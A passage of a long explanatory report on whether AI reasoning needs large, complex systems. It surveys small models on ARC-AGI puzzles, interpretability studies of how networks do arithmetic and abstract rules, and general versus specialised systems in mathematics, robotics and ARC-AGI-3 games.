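| Two layers, with far fewer updates per round | 5 million | 73.7% |
| Hierarchical Reasoning Model | 27 million | 55.0% |

Extra computation improved the results, but extra parameters made them worse, probably because a larger network can more easily memorise 1,000 puzzles. For this task, at least, the amount of computation used to run the trained system mattered more than its size.

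### Which parts matter

TRM is a simplified version of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) in the table. HRM has a brain-inspired design with two four-layer networks, one of which updates more often than the other. It scored 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1 and about 5% on ARC-AGI-2.

ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, investigated which parts of HRM were responsible for its performance, and Jolicoeur-Martineau summarises the results. Training the model to improve its answer over several rounds, instead of answering once, raised accuracy from 19% to 39%. The two-speed design was the most elaborate part of the system and had the most elaborate justification, but it added only about three points, since an ordinary network in its place reached 35.7%.

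TRM still kept two states, y and z, because versions with a single state did much worse. In *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026) found a way to use just one. When they simply merged the two, the network solved over 99% of the training Sudokus but only about 55% of new ones. They then made each number in the state an average over the network's recent outputs. Some numbers average over one output and others over dozens, and the network's final answer depends only on the slow-changing ones. This version solved 91% of new Sudokus, and 97% when it ran for 64 rounds instead of 16.

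The simpler design also scored 50.0% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8.3% on ARC-AGI-2, compared with 44.6% and 7.8% for TRM. The gain on ARC-AGI-1 is about 22 puzzles out of 400. The gain on ARC-AGI-2 is less than one puzzle out of 120, which is too small to be meaningful. Glass and colleagues removed parts only in the Sudoku experiments, so it is uncertain whether the same parts matter for ARC, where every puzzle has a different rule.

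The loop may not be essential for ARC either. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small, ordinary transformer that writes the answer one cell at a time. After an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card, it scored 44% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7% on ARC-AGI-2, nearly the same as TRM. Several quite different designs reach similar scores, which suggests that much of their performance comes from something they share.

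### Where the rules are stored

These models all learn each puzzle's rule by training on its example pairs. A person looks at the examples and then at the test grid, but TRM and HRM see only one input grid at a time, with a label that identifies the puzzle. They train on the example pairs of both the training and evaluation puzzles, but never on the answers to the test grids. Vakde's transformer also trains on the evaluation puzzles' examples and learns a separate set of numbers for each puzzle.

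In December 2025, Roye-Azar and colleagues tested how much TRM depends on these labels in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*. When they replaced the correct label with a blank or random one, accuracy fell to zero. They also found that TRM usually reached its answer in the first round and gained little from later ones. It gained more from voting, in which it solves up to 1,000 rotated, mirrored or recoloured variants of a puzzle and picks the most common answer. Voting added about 11 percentage points over a single try.

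TRM can't be expected to answer correctly without the label, because it has no other information about which rule to use. But the result does show that the finished network does not infer rules from examples. The learning program infers them during training by adjusting the network's parameters, and the network then applies them. ARC Prize found something similar with HRM, which scored 31% when trained only on the example pairs of the evaluation puzzles and 41% when also trained on the other training puzzles. Most of HRM's ability therefore came from training on the puzzles it had to solve, and comparatively little came from experience with other rules.

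*Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC* (2026) describes a stricter set-up that separates initial training from adaptation to new puzzles. It trains TRM once on known puzzles, then, for each new puzzle, adjusts the parameters of a fresh copy on that puzzle's examples (test-time training). This set-up is closer to what Chollet means by acquiring a skill, because the new puzzles cannot influence the initial training.

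The usual count of 7 million parameters for TRM leaves out the numbers it stores for the labels. Each variant of a puzzle has its own label, and TRM stores 512 numbers per label. With roughly 1,000 puzzles and up to 1,000 variants of each, that can add about 500 million numbers.

Most of those numbers must be redundant, though, because a trained system cannot contain more information than its learning program, data and random seed. A grid of the maximum size takes 900 × log₂ 10 ≈ 3,000 bits to write down. With about four pairs of grids per puzzle, 1,000 puzzles take about 3 megabytes even if every grid is that large. The program creates the variants itself, so they don't need to be stored. The Kolmogorov complexity of TRM, including its table, is therefore at most about 3 megabytes plus the code, while the 7 million parameters alone take up 28 megabytes at four bytes each. Recovering TRM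 from this shorter description would require running the whole training again.

### Solving a puzzle by compressing it

*ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* describes CompressARC, which learns only from the puzzle it is trying to solve. For each puzzle, it trains a new network of about 76,000 parameters from scratch and discards it afterwards.

CompressARC trains its network to reproduce the puzzle's known grids from random numbers while minimising the description length. This length is the number of bits needed to specify the random numbers plus the number needed to correct any mistakes in the network's output. A network that has captured the rule makes few mistakes, so the total is low. The network also produces a grid for the missing answer, and that grid is CompressARC's solution.

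ARC Prize puts CompressARC's accuracy at 20 to 34% on ARC-AGI-1, depending on the puzzle set, and 4% on ARC-AGI-2. These scores are lower than TRM's but in one way more impressive, because CompressARC has no earlier puzzles to learn from. Its experience, in Chollet's sense, is therefore about as small as it can be.

Its priors are larger. The design treats rotated, mirrored and recoloured versions of a puzzle alike, and it has built-in operations for grids, such as passing information along rows and columns. People chose these features because they knew what ARC puzzles look like. The features take little code, but without them the method would be far less likely to find a rule from three examples.

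A program can also search for short rules without any neural network. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, built AlexNot, which looks for the programs that best compress a puzzle. It repeatedly modifies candidate programs and keeps the better ones. Hand-written pattern detectors, based on the same early human concepts that Chollet used, guide the search. AlexNot solved 16 of the 120 public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles (13.3%) in about 30 seconds of processor time each.

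This is similar to Levin search, but AlexNot can find some rules in seconds because its language already contains suitable concepts, so the programs it needs are short. A few hand-written concepts can therefore replace an enormous amount of computation, at least in a domain where people know which concepts matter. The low score suggests that its current concepts cover only a fraction of the rules, or that the search often misses combinations of concepts.

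### The 2026 competition

ARC Prize runs a yearly contest on Kaggle, a website for data science competitions. The grand prize for ARC-AGI-2 required a score of 85% on the private puzzles, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*. Each entry has to run without internet access on four Nvidia L4 graphics chips for at most 12 hours. With 240 hidden puzzles, that leaves an average of three minutes per puzzle.

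In 2025 the best entry scored 24.03%. On 4 December 2026, ARC Prize announced that four teams had passed 85%. Yi-Chia Chen, working with the Austrian research group Fields Model Initiative, won with a score of 91.25%. Their press release, on FinanzNachrichten (2026), describes the system as offline and based on open-source AI, but does not give the number of parameters or explain the method.

The contest's hardware roughly limits the model's size. The four chips have 96 gigabytes of memory in total, which can hold at most 192 billion parameters at four bits each, with no room for anything else. Running a larger model would require repeatedly loading parts of it from elsewhere, which would be slow. A system that solves nine out of ten ARC-AGI-2 puzzles therefore fits on fairly modest hardware, but that hardware could hold a model more than 20,000 times as large as TRM.

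*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a network with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard. That score would have beaten the previous year's winner, which used a network of up to 4 billion parameters built from a general language model.

The experiments by Nguyen and Trinh allow a comparison with larger models under the same limits. The public leaderboard uses the semi-private puzzles, and so do all the scores in this table:

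| Model | Parameters | Starting point | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model in Faisal's report | 76 million | trained from scratch | 35.69% |
| Improved version of the 2025 winner | 4 billion | language model, then ARC-style puzzles | 33.06% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | general reasoning model | 44.03% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 125 billion | general reasoning model | 56.67% |

The 4-billion-parameter model reached 34.86% in its best run, about the same as the 76-million-parameter model. It was about 50 times larger and trained on a huge amount of text, with no visible advantage. The two general reasoning models did better, but they differ in more than size. They also write out long chains of thought and produce programs, which the software around them checks against the examples. Better use of the 12 hours explained most of the 27-billion-parameter model's rise from 26.81% to 44.03%.

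Nguyen and Trinh also shrank the largest model, which has 512 specialised sub-networks per layer and uses only a few for each token. They removed 216 of the 512 (42%), keeping those used most for ARC puzzles and program code. This freed memory, so the model could work on more puzzles at once. A large part of a general model is evidently unnecessary for this narrow task. However, the sub-networks had to be chosen carefully, because selecting them only by how often they were used reduced accuracy.

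For their other main experiment, they built 12,000 artificial rules and 95,993 puzzles that use them, and checked that every rule behaved differently from all the others. Training the 4-billion-parameter model on these puzzles did not help. Training it further on just 1,920 real puzzles raised the average score from 28.96% to 31.72%, and no version that included the artificial puzzles did better.

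A model can train on an enormous number of tasks and still miss the kinds it needs. The 12,000 rules are all different, but 10,000 of them come from seven families of programs, so they differ mostly in how they combine a few building blocks. Puzzles that people invent probably draw on a wider range of concepts.

### From puzzle solvers to general intelligence

The small models are good evidence against one version of the complexity claim, because they show that a fair amount of the ability to infer unfamiliar rules from a few examples doesn't require a large and intricate system. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes perhaps the clearest example, a transformer with 75 million parameters that solved about 76% of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles with just over four hours of training and testing on a single chip.

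But all these systems are narrow by the definition used here, because they can only work on coloured grids. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) points out that systems trained on ARC puzzles absorb the benchmark's particular mix of rules into their parameters. Vakde adds that every concept in the evaluation puzzles also occurs in the training puzzles. The evaluation puzzles therefore test whether a system can recombine familiar concepts in new ways, which is a real but limited form of abstraction.

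The drop between the two benchmarks shows how limited these models are. TRM fell from 45% to 8%, and Cognizant's model from 76% to about 17%, although the format and basic concepts stayed the same and only the rules became harder. A person who can solve three-quarters of the first set would find the second harder, but their score would not fall that much. The 76-million-parameter model's 35.69% shows that small models can make up part of the drop.

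Chollet anticipated this problem in 2019, when he noted that winning Kaggle entries are often too specialised to use on the real version of the task. He also argued that no single skill demonstrates intelligence unless that skill is learning a broad range of new tasks. He designed ARC to test this ability, but years of public contests have weakened the test, because developers now know what the puzzles are like and can build that knowledge into their designs and training data. In Chollet's formula, that raises priors (P) and experience (E), which lowers the intelligence that a given score indicates.

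The learning programs are more general than the networks they produce. The same short procedure trains TRM to solve Sudokus, find paths through mazes and do ARC puzzles, just as a single procedure trains AlphaZero to play three board games. But people still had to make adjustments. TRM uses attention for mazes and ARC, but for Sudoku Jolicoeur-Martineau replaced it with a simpler operation, which raised accuracy from 74.7% to 87.4%. A program could make that choice itself by trying both, which would take twice the training compute and a few extra lines of code.

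An experiment that tested general intelligence more directly would have to extend one small learning program from grid puzzles to unrelated domains, such as language and physical movement, and record how much code and built-in knowledge each new domain required. If each domain required less than the one before, a short general program would look likely. If every domain needed its own equivalent of CompressARC's grid operations, the whole program could become long even though each part was small.

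## Evidence from inside trained networks: one reasoning mechanism or many

A short learning program can produce a network that solves a task with one general procedure or with thousands of special-case rules. Both kinds of network can get the same test score, so we can't tell from scores alone how many mechanisms training produced. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out by examining a network's internal computation. They have found compact procedures in some cases and collections of special-case rules in others.

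### How researchers trace a computation

In each layer of a transformer, units called attention heads gather information from other positions in the text, and simpler units called neurons then process each position separately. Researchers can record the activity of every head and neuron, but activity that tracks something interesting may not affect the model's answer, so they also change the activity and see whether the answer changes.

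Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, used a common method called activation patching to study arithmetic in four language models. For the problem 226 − 68, it works like this:

1. Run the model on another problem, such as 21 + 17, and save the activity of every part.
2. Run the model on 226 − 68, but replace the output of one part with its saved value.
3. Measure how far the model's probabilities shift from 158 towards 38.

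A large shift means the part matters. In a related method, ablation, researchers switch a part off or fix it at its average value. If the model can still do the task after they ablate everything outside a small set of parts, they call that set a circuit.

### Addition by rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, which means dividing the sum by 113 and keeping only the remainder. A clock adds hours modulo 12, so five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock.

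The network learned to add by rotation. On a clock, each hour is 30°, so 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. Together they make 420°, or a full turn plus 60°, which is the position of 2. The network represents each number by the sine and cosine of its angle and combines them using

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

and the matching formula for sines. It then gives each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), where w is the angle per step. The right answer scores 1, the highest possible value.

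On the 12-hour clock, the neighbouring answers 1 and 3 score 0.87, close to the right answer's score of 1. A second clock, whose hand moves 150° per hour, gives them −0.87. Adding the two scores gives 2 for the right answer, 0 for its neighbours and at most 1 for anything else. Nanda and colleagues' network used five such clocks, each with a different angle per step. When they removed those five frequencies, the network did no better than chance, but removing the other 95% of frequencies slightly improved its performance.

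The network soon memorised the 30% of pairs it trained on but failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it suddenly solved nearly all the other pairs too, a delayed jump known as grokking. The rotation method had been developing gradually before the jump. The jump came when weight decay, a training rule that shrinks parameters towards zero, removed the memorised answers.

Listing the answers to the roughly 3,800 training sums takes about 26,000 bits. Describing the general procedure takes about 30 bits to name its five frequencies, plus the bits needed to state the formula. The procedure is therefore much shorter than the memorised list, although the network that carries it out has about 226,000 parameters.

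*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found that a transformer handles multiplication modulo a prime number by turning it into addition. For example, modulo 7, 2 equals 3² and 4 equals 3⁴. Adding the exponents gives 3⁶, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 7, as does 2 × 4 = 8. Earlier researchers had found no simple structure in such networks because they looked for the repeating patterns that suit addition. A single compact mechanism can therefore look like many unrelated ones until researchers find the right way to describe it.

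The number of mechanisms also depends on how finely one distinguishes them. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), earlier work found that different training settings led to different circuits for modular addition, and that networks without attention used many more frequencies than transformers. The paper proposes a single abstract algorithm that covers these circuits.

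### Copying patterns and following abstract rules

Language models also contain general mechanisms. One of the simplest is the induction head, an attention head that copies earlier patterns. If a text mentions "Ada Lovelace" and later "Ada" again, the induction head finds the first "Ada" and makes "Lovelace" more likely to come next. It works for any pair of words, including pairs that never occurred in training.

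Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for a version of this mechanism that works on roles instead of words. They gave Llama3-70B, an open model from Meta, two examples of a rule and asked it to complete a third. The answer to "cat pen cat, sun map sun, key hat" is "key", because the rule is ABA, and the answer to "cat pen pen, sun map map, key hat" is "hat", because the rule is ABB. The model got 95% right, even though the words were random and associations between them could not help.

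Three groups of attention heads do most of the work:

1. Symbol abstraction heads compare the words in each example and mark the last one as a repeat of the first word (A) or the second (B).
2. Symbolic induction heads use the earlier examples to predict which role comes next.
3. Retrieval heads look up the word that has this role in the new example.

To show that the first two groups carry roles, the researchers compared examples such as "cat pen cat" and "pen cat cat". The final "cat" has role A in the first and role B in the second. Copying the heads' activity from one prompt into the other moved the model towards the answer given by the source prompt's rule. Ablating the most important heads in any of the three groups quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to almost zero. Ablating less important heads in the same layers had this effect only when nearly all were ablated.

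This is good evidence that training can produce variables, which reasoning needs, without anyone building them in. But the variables are imperfect, because the first two groups' output also contains some information about the specific words. Yang and colleagues suggest this could explain why language models reason better about some subjects than others. The symbolic induction heads are mostly different from the ordinary induction heads, so the model has separate mechanisms for two closely related jobs.

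### Varied data and general mechanisms

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained networks from scratch on similar puzzles to see what makes such mechanisms appear. They replaced a network's internal representation of one rule with that of the other and measured how often the answer changed to match. The table gives this "flip rate" for transformers the size of GPT-2, usually at the point when they first solved 95% of new puzzles:

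| Words in the training data | Rules | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 0% |
| 100 | 2 | 5% |
| 100 | 10 | 95% |
| 500 or more | 2 | close to 100% |

The network trained on 100 words and two rules could solve new puzzles, but it relied on statistics about individual words. With much longer training, it developed the general mechanism as well.

The network's design mattered much less. Li and Webb removed several features of the transformer that seem useful for handling symbols, and the average flip rate stayed at 90% or more. Even a network with no attention reached 100%, though it needed about twice as many training steps to solve the puzzles. This weakens the argument that a learning program must contain special code for symbols, at least for rules this simple. But the network without attention had to handle only five words at a time, and nobody has worked out how it applies the rule.

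The transformers also developed only one of the three groups of heads that Yang and colleagues had found, the symbol abstraction heads. They applied the rule by rotating their internal representation of the words instead of using the other two groups. Li and Webb suspect that producing those two groups would require a wider variety of rules.

### Arithmetic from many partial rules

Ordinary arithmetic in language models looks less tidy. In Llama3-8B, Nikankin and colleagues found that about 200 neurons per layer (1.5% of the layer) were enough to produce most correct answers. Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. For 226 − 68, one neuron responds because the answer is between 150 and 180, and others may respond because the first number is even. Each makes certain answers slightly more likely, and together they favour 158. The researchers sorted 91% of the important neurons by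 the type of pattern they respond to, and call the collection a "bag of heuristics".

They tested this by switching off all the neurons of one type. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, on problems that fit the type, and by less on other problems. The model still solved many of the affected problems because several types contribute to each answer. For each operation, such as addition, about 45% of the important neurons were important only for that operation.

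Partial rules can still combine into a nearly exact method. Suppose some neurons boost answers between 150 and 180 and others boost answers that end in 8. Only 158, 168 and 178 get both boosts, and if a third group boosts answers below 165, only 158 gets all three.

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) reports instead that three language models place numbers on a helix and add them by rotation, much as Nanda and colleagues' network does. This account and Nikankin and colleagues' account of heuristics may partly describe the same thing. A position on a helix combines an angle, which can record a remainder such as the last digit, with a height, which records size. Neurons that take input from a helix could therefore respond to remainders and ranges, which are two of the heuristic types. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use such periodic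 features but consider them only part of the mechanism.

The models Nikankin and colleagues studied process a number such as 226 as a single token, which makes column-by-column addition difficult. Models that split numbers differently might also learn a different method.

A follow-up from July 2026 suggests that models reuse the heuristics widely. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, gave three Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters the same calculations as symbols, Python code and word problems. A small set of neurons was important in all three formats. When a model solved a calculation in one format but failed in another, copying these neurons' activity from the successful run into the failed one corrected over 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction.

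The researchers conclude that the formats share a circuit, and that failures occur when the activity in that circuit is wrong. The copying test is weaker evidence than it appears from the figure, because these neurons are in layers where the answer is already becoming readable. The copied activity may therefore contain the answer itself. If so, the test shows only that the formats share the last stage of the calculation.

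Models seem to share facts across tasks less widely than arithmetic. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) found that models often encode a fact separately for different kinds of task. A model that learns a fact from multiple-choice questions may be slow to use it when completing a sentence, or may never use it there.

### The fractured representation hypothesis

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) argue in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* that ordinary training tends to produce patchworks even when a network's output is perfect. They compared two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull by calculating the colour of each pixel from its position. One came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. The researchers trained the other to copy the first network's picture.

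In the Picbreeder network, the same neurons produce both sides of the skull, and changing a single parameter can open the mouth or make the skull wink. The trained copy builds the two sides separately, and changing any of its parameters distorts the picture. Kumar and colleagues call the copy's structure a "fractured entangled representation", fractured because the network stores one idea in several pieces and entangled because changing one feature disturbs others.

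The researchers suspect that language models have the same problem. GPT-3 correctly counted 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers as 9 things, but counted 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese as 10. GPT-4 no longer makes this mistake, though the researchers point out that wider training might only have hidden the fracture. Anthropic's Claude calculates 36 + 59 partly with a rough rule that about 40 plus about 50 makes about 92.

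The skulls show clearly that identical outputs can come from very different mechanisms. They are weaker evidence about language models, because learning what skulls have in common would do little to improve a network that draws only one picture. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that training on many skulls might unify the representation. GPT-3's mistake is also hard to interpret without looking inside the model, since a single counting mechanism could give both answers if it received poorer input about animals.

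Other results suggest that networks can both separate and share what they learn. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) reports that transformers trained on data from several independent hidden processes represent each process separately, even when they have room for a combined representation. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that in successive generations of language models, a growing share of neurons serves several languages, and that switching off these shared neurons does disproportionate damage.

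Changing the training method can also help. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, trained a second network to compress the main network's internal activity, and rewarded the main network for being easy to compress. Networks that drew pictures became visibly more regular inside. On division modulo 97, a transformer trained this way generalised in about a twelfth of the steps needed with weight decay alone. They have not yet tried the method on language models. If it works there, a fairly small addition to the learning program could replace many partial mechanisms with fewer general ones.

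### How much information the parameters hold

*Physics of Language Models* (2024) used controlled datasets to show that language models can store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, even after quantisation reduces each parameter to 8 bits. A model with 7 billion parameters could therefore store 14 billion bits of facts, which the paper estimates is more than English Wikipedia and textbooks contain combined.

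Pruning, which removes parts of a trained network, can even improve its accuracy on new data. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025), Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues trained an image classifier on data in which 10% of the labels were random, so it could learn those labels only by memorising them. They then removed the components most involved in memorisation. The share of random labels that the network reproduced fell from 82% to 3.5%, and its accuracy on new images rose from 67% to 72%.

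Compression also gives the kind of mathematical guarantee that Goldblum and colleagues applied to their image network. If a network compresses to C bits and trains on n independent examples, its error rate on new examples will very probably exceed its training error by no more than about √(C/n). This is because at most 2^C networks have descriptions of that length, so with enough training examples, any of them is unlikely to do well on those examples by luck. For a network of 2 billion bits trained on 10 million documents, the limit is about 14, which is useless because an error rate cannot exceed 1. If the network compresses to 100,000 bits, the limit is 0.1.

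*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) obtained the first useful guarantees of this kind for language models. It compressed the difference between a network's random starting parameters and its trained ones, since a short seed can recreate the starting parameters. Larger models learned more compressed representations of the data and had better guarantees, which is evidence that they are not simply better at memorising.

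However, *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) points out that the compressed models in the earlier work wrote ungrammatical text. It extended the guarantees to models with up to 70 billion parameters by counting tokens instead of documents, which makes n much larger. These results show that language models capture real regularities in text. They can't show whether the models use one general procedure or many partial rules, because a collection of partial rules can also be much smaller than the data.

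### Facts, procedures and the "cognitive core"

Karpathy has proposed separating a model's reasoning ability from its store of facts. *Andrej Karpathy on LLM cognitive deficits* quotes him describing a "cognitive core" as "a few billion param model that maximally sacrifices encyclopedic knowledge for capability". Such a model could look up facts as needed. He has also suggested that models might handle unfamiliar problems better if they remembered less.

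*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) gives one reason to expect that a core could be small. Procedures can often be compressed, but many facts cannot. For example, nobody can derive a particular university's founding year from general principles, and specifying one of about 500 plausible years takes about 9 bits.

Li tested models on 1,400 factual questions, from well-known facts to very obscure ones. Across 93 models with publicly available weights and between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters, the score rose steadily with the logarithm of the parameter count. At a given size, newer models did not score measurably better than older ones. On standard benchmarks, by contrast, a 2026 model with 7 billion parameters can match a 2023 model with 70 billion. This suggests that better training has mostly reduced the number of parameters needed for procedures, not for facts. But Li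 compares test scores, not the number of parameters each kind of ability uses. The difference may also arise because developers have more reason to train for popular benchmarks than for obscure facts.

Merullo and colleagues came closer to testing the cognitive core directly. Their method measures how strongly small changes to different combinations of parameters affect a model's predictions, averaged over many texts. Combinations that many texts rely on have a large average effect, while those that serve only a few memorised passages have a small one. The researchers removed low-effect combinations from three layers of OLMo-2 7B, a language model with public training data, and compared it with the original:

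| Ability | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions from a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Recalling facts | 74–86% |
| Mathematics with a lot of arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised passages | 3–16% |

Logical reasoning therefore depends much less on the removed parts than factual recall does, as Karpathy's proposal requires. *Understanding memorization via loss curvature*, from the researchers' employer, Goodfire, also connects this result to his proposal. Recall of rare facts declined most, while recall of some common facts hardly changed.

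Arithmetic is a procedure, but the edit hurt it at least as much as factual recall. In one word problem, the edited model wrote the same reasoning as the original up to the final sum, 20 + 80 + 160, and then gave 220 instead of 260. This fits the finding that arithmetic in language models depends on many narrow rules. The method seems to separate widely shared mechanisms from narrowly used ones, rather than procedures from facts, so a core without the narrow rules might need a calculator for arithmetic.

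The experiment also leaves the size of a possible core unknown, because the edited model kept most of its parameters and facts. The blogger Sean Goedecke doubts that a small core would work, because a model may be unable to use a technique without stored examples. He also cites research by Anthropic in which larger models had more abstract concepts. For example, a question about dogs activated only "dog" in a small model, but also concepts like "animal" or "pet" in a large one.

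Another approach is to train a small reasoning model from the start. *HRM-Text* (2026) describes a compact recurrent language model that does well on the math benchmarks MATH and GSM8K without the broad factual knowledge of models trained on trillions of tokens. Its developers suggest connecting such a model to a separate store of facts, but have not yet done so. On a smaller scale, Saponati, in *building a cognitive core 1*, found that artificial training data improved the mathematical reasoning of models with 0.8 billion parameters. Both projects mainly demonstrate reasoning in mathematics, where a problem usually states most of the facts needed to solve it. A reasoning core may be harder to build for a field such as medicine, where someone must already know a good deal to decide what to look up.

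## Evidence from deployed systems: general models, specialised models and added software

Deployed AI systems combine a trained network with other software, such as search procedures, proof checkers and memory. If every new ability needed its own software, the systems' code would have grown longer as they became more general. Mathematics and interactive games are good places to check this, because specialised and general systems have attempted the same problems.

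### Mathematics

In 2024 the leading mathematical systems were specialised. *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) described Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, which combined a hand-written deduction engine with a language model. The engine listed everything that followed from the known facts. When it could not finish the proof, the language model, which had about 150 million parameters and was trained on artificial geometry proofs, added a point or line to the diagram, and the engine tried again. For example, to prove that a triangle with two equal sides has two equal angles, the model can add the midpoint of the third side. This splits the triangle into halves that the engine can show to be identical.

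AlphaProof, also from Google DeepMind, applied AlphaZero's search and reinforcement learning to the steps of a proof instead of the moves of a game. It wrote proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, so it could receive rewards without a human judge. A version of Google's Gemini language model translated problems from ordinary language into Lean for AlphaProof to train on.

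At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, AlphaProof and a newer version of AlphaGeometry solved four of the six problems. They scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. People first had to translate the problems into formal language, and some solutions took up to three days, while students have nine hours for the whole contest.

A year later, general language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 points, enough for gold. They read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language, within the students' time limit. OpenAI said its model used no tools. Google DeepMind's model, a version of Gemini called Deep Think, explored several lines of reasoning in parallel.

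The general systems therefore did better even though they had no geometry engine or translation step. They still had some help specific to mathematics, since Google DeepMind trained its model on a collection of good solutions and put general hints about Olympiad problems in its instructions. Part of the specialisation had moved from software into data, much as Stockfish's chess knowledge moved from hand-written rules into parameters.

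In November 2026 a general model helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture with consequences for how prime numbers are distributed. According to El País' *Cómo evaluar una IA para delegar tareas en empresas de software*, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with the company's model Claude and presented the argument in Lean. A week later Andrew Sutherland of MIT reported that several independent programs had accepted the proof and that it proved the intended statement.

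The result is known to have involved a general model, a mathematician and a proof checker, so it doesn't show what Claude could have done alone. The proof checker, Lean, is software for mathematics, but it works for any theorem and doesn't need to be extended for each new problem.

The first Lean proof had 17.4 million lines. Anthropic then used Claude to cut it to 76,000, according to thezvi in *AI #196*. The first version was about 230 times longer than necessary, so the length of a first working system is not good evidence of how long it has to be.

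### Robots and proteins

The best specialised systems still lead in robot control, though perhaps not for long. RoboDojo is a benchmark in which an AI controls a simulated two-armed robot using camera images. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Claude Fable 5.2, from November 2026, scored 64.9%. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, scored 27.6%, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 29.8%. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Anthropic as saying that the new model outperformed "most AI systems built specifically to control robots", so at least one specialised system presumably did better. Anthropic also says the model has improved even on robot tasks it never explicitly trained on.

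In protein design, general and specialised systems have divided the work. El País describes an experiment in which an early version of GPT-6.2 proposed structures for small proteins meant to attach to five targets linked to cancer and immune disorders. Specialised tools then helped complete the designs and choose among them. Of the 322 candidates tested in the laboratory, 35 attached to the right target, including at least one for each target.

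### Games without instructions

A fairer test of generality uses tasks that nobody could have written software for in advance. ARC Prize tried to build such a test with its third benchmark, described in the technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). It replaces the static puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 with 135 small games, played one action at a time on a 64-by-64 grid. Players are not told the rules or the goal, so they must experiment to learn what each action does and how to win. Later levels combine the mechanics of earlier ones in harder ways.

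According to *Schema* (2026), 25 of the games are public. ARC Prize uses another 55, called semi-private, for its own tests of models, and the last 55 are for competitions.

The score depends on how many actions the player needs. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the formula for a completed level as

score = (human actions / AI actions)²

If a person needs 10 actions and a model needs 100, the model scores 1%. Only actions count, so thinking does not lower the score. Later levels carry more weight. ARC Prize planned to stop models at five times the human action count, and a model that finished a level at that limit would score 4% on it. A model can therefore complete some levels and still score close to zero.

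The Decoder's March 2026 article says a level's score cannot exceed 100%. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (November 2026) gives the maximum as 115%, which a player reaches by using about 7% fewer actions than the human baseline.

That baseline is demanding. The Decoder describes it as the second-best result among ten first-time players. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. Someone who finished every level with 44% more actions than the baseline would get that score. So 100% means playing as efficiently as a good human beginner, and a model at 50% may be close to an average beginner.

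Early models fell far short of that. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* (May 2026) reviewed 160 recordings of the two models playing. The models often noticed what an action did without working out what it was for. They also mistook new games for familiar ones, such as Tetris or Breakout, and wasted actions testing the wrong rules.

A model could also pass one level with a wrong interpretation of the game, then fail the next because of it. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 finished the first level of one game in 37 actions while wrongly treating clicks as a way to teleport its character. The second level required it to push objects and match shapes, but the model had not learned the rule that connected the two levels, so it clicked on each target and never recovered.

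### From below 1% to 100%

ARC Prize tests models with two kinds of harness, defined in its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*. In the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long conversations. The table gives scores from 2026, mostly for models that set a record. Scores from before September come from the official harness of the time.

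| Month | Model | Official or Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | – |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| Early July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| Late July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
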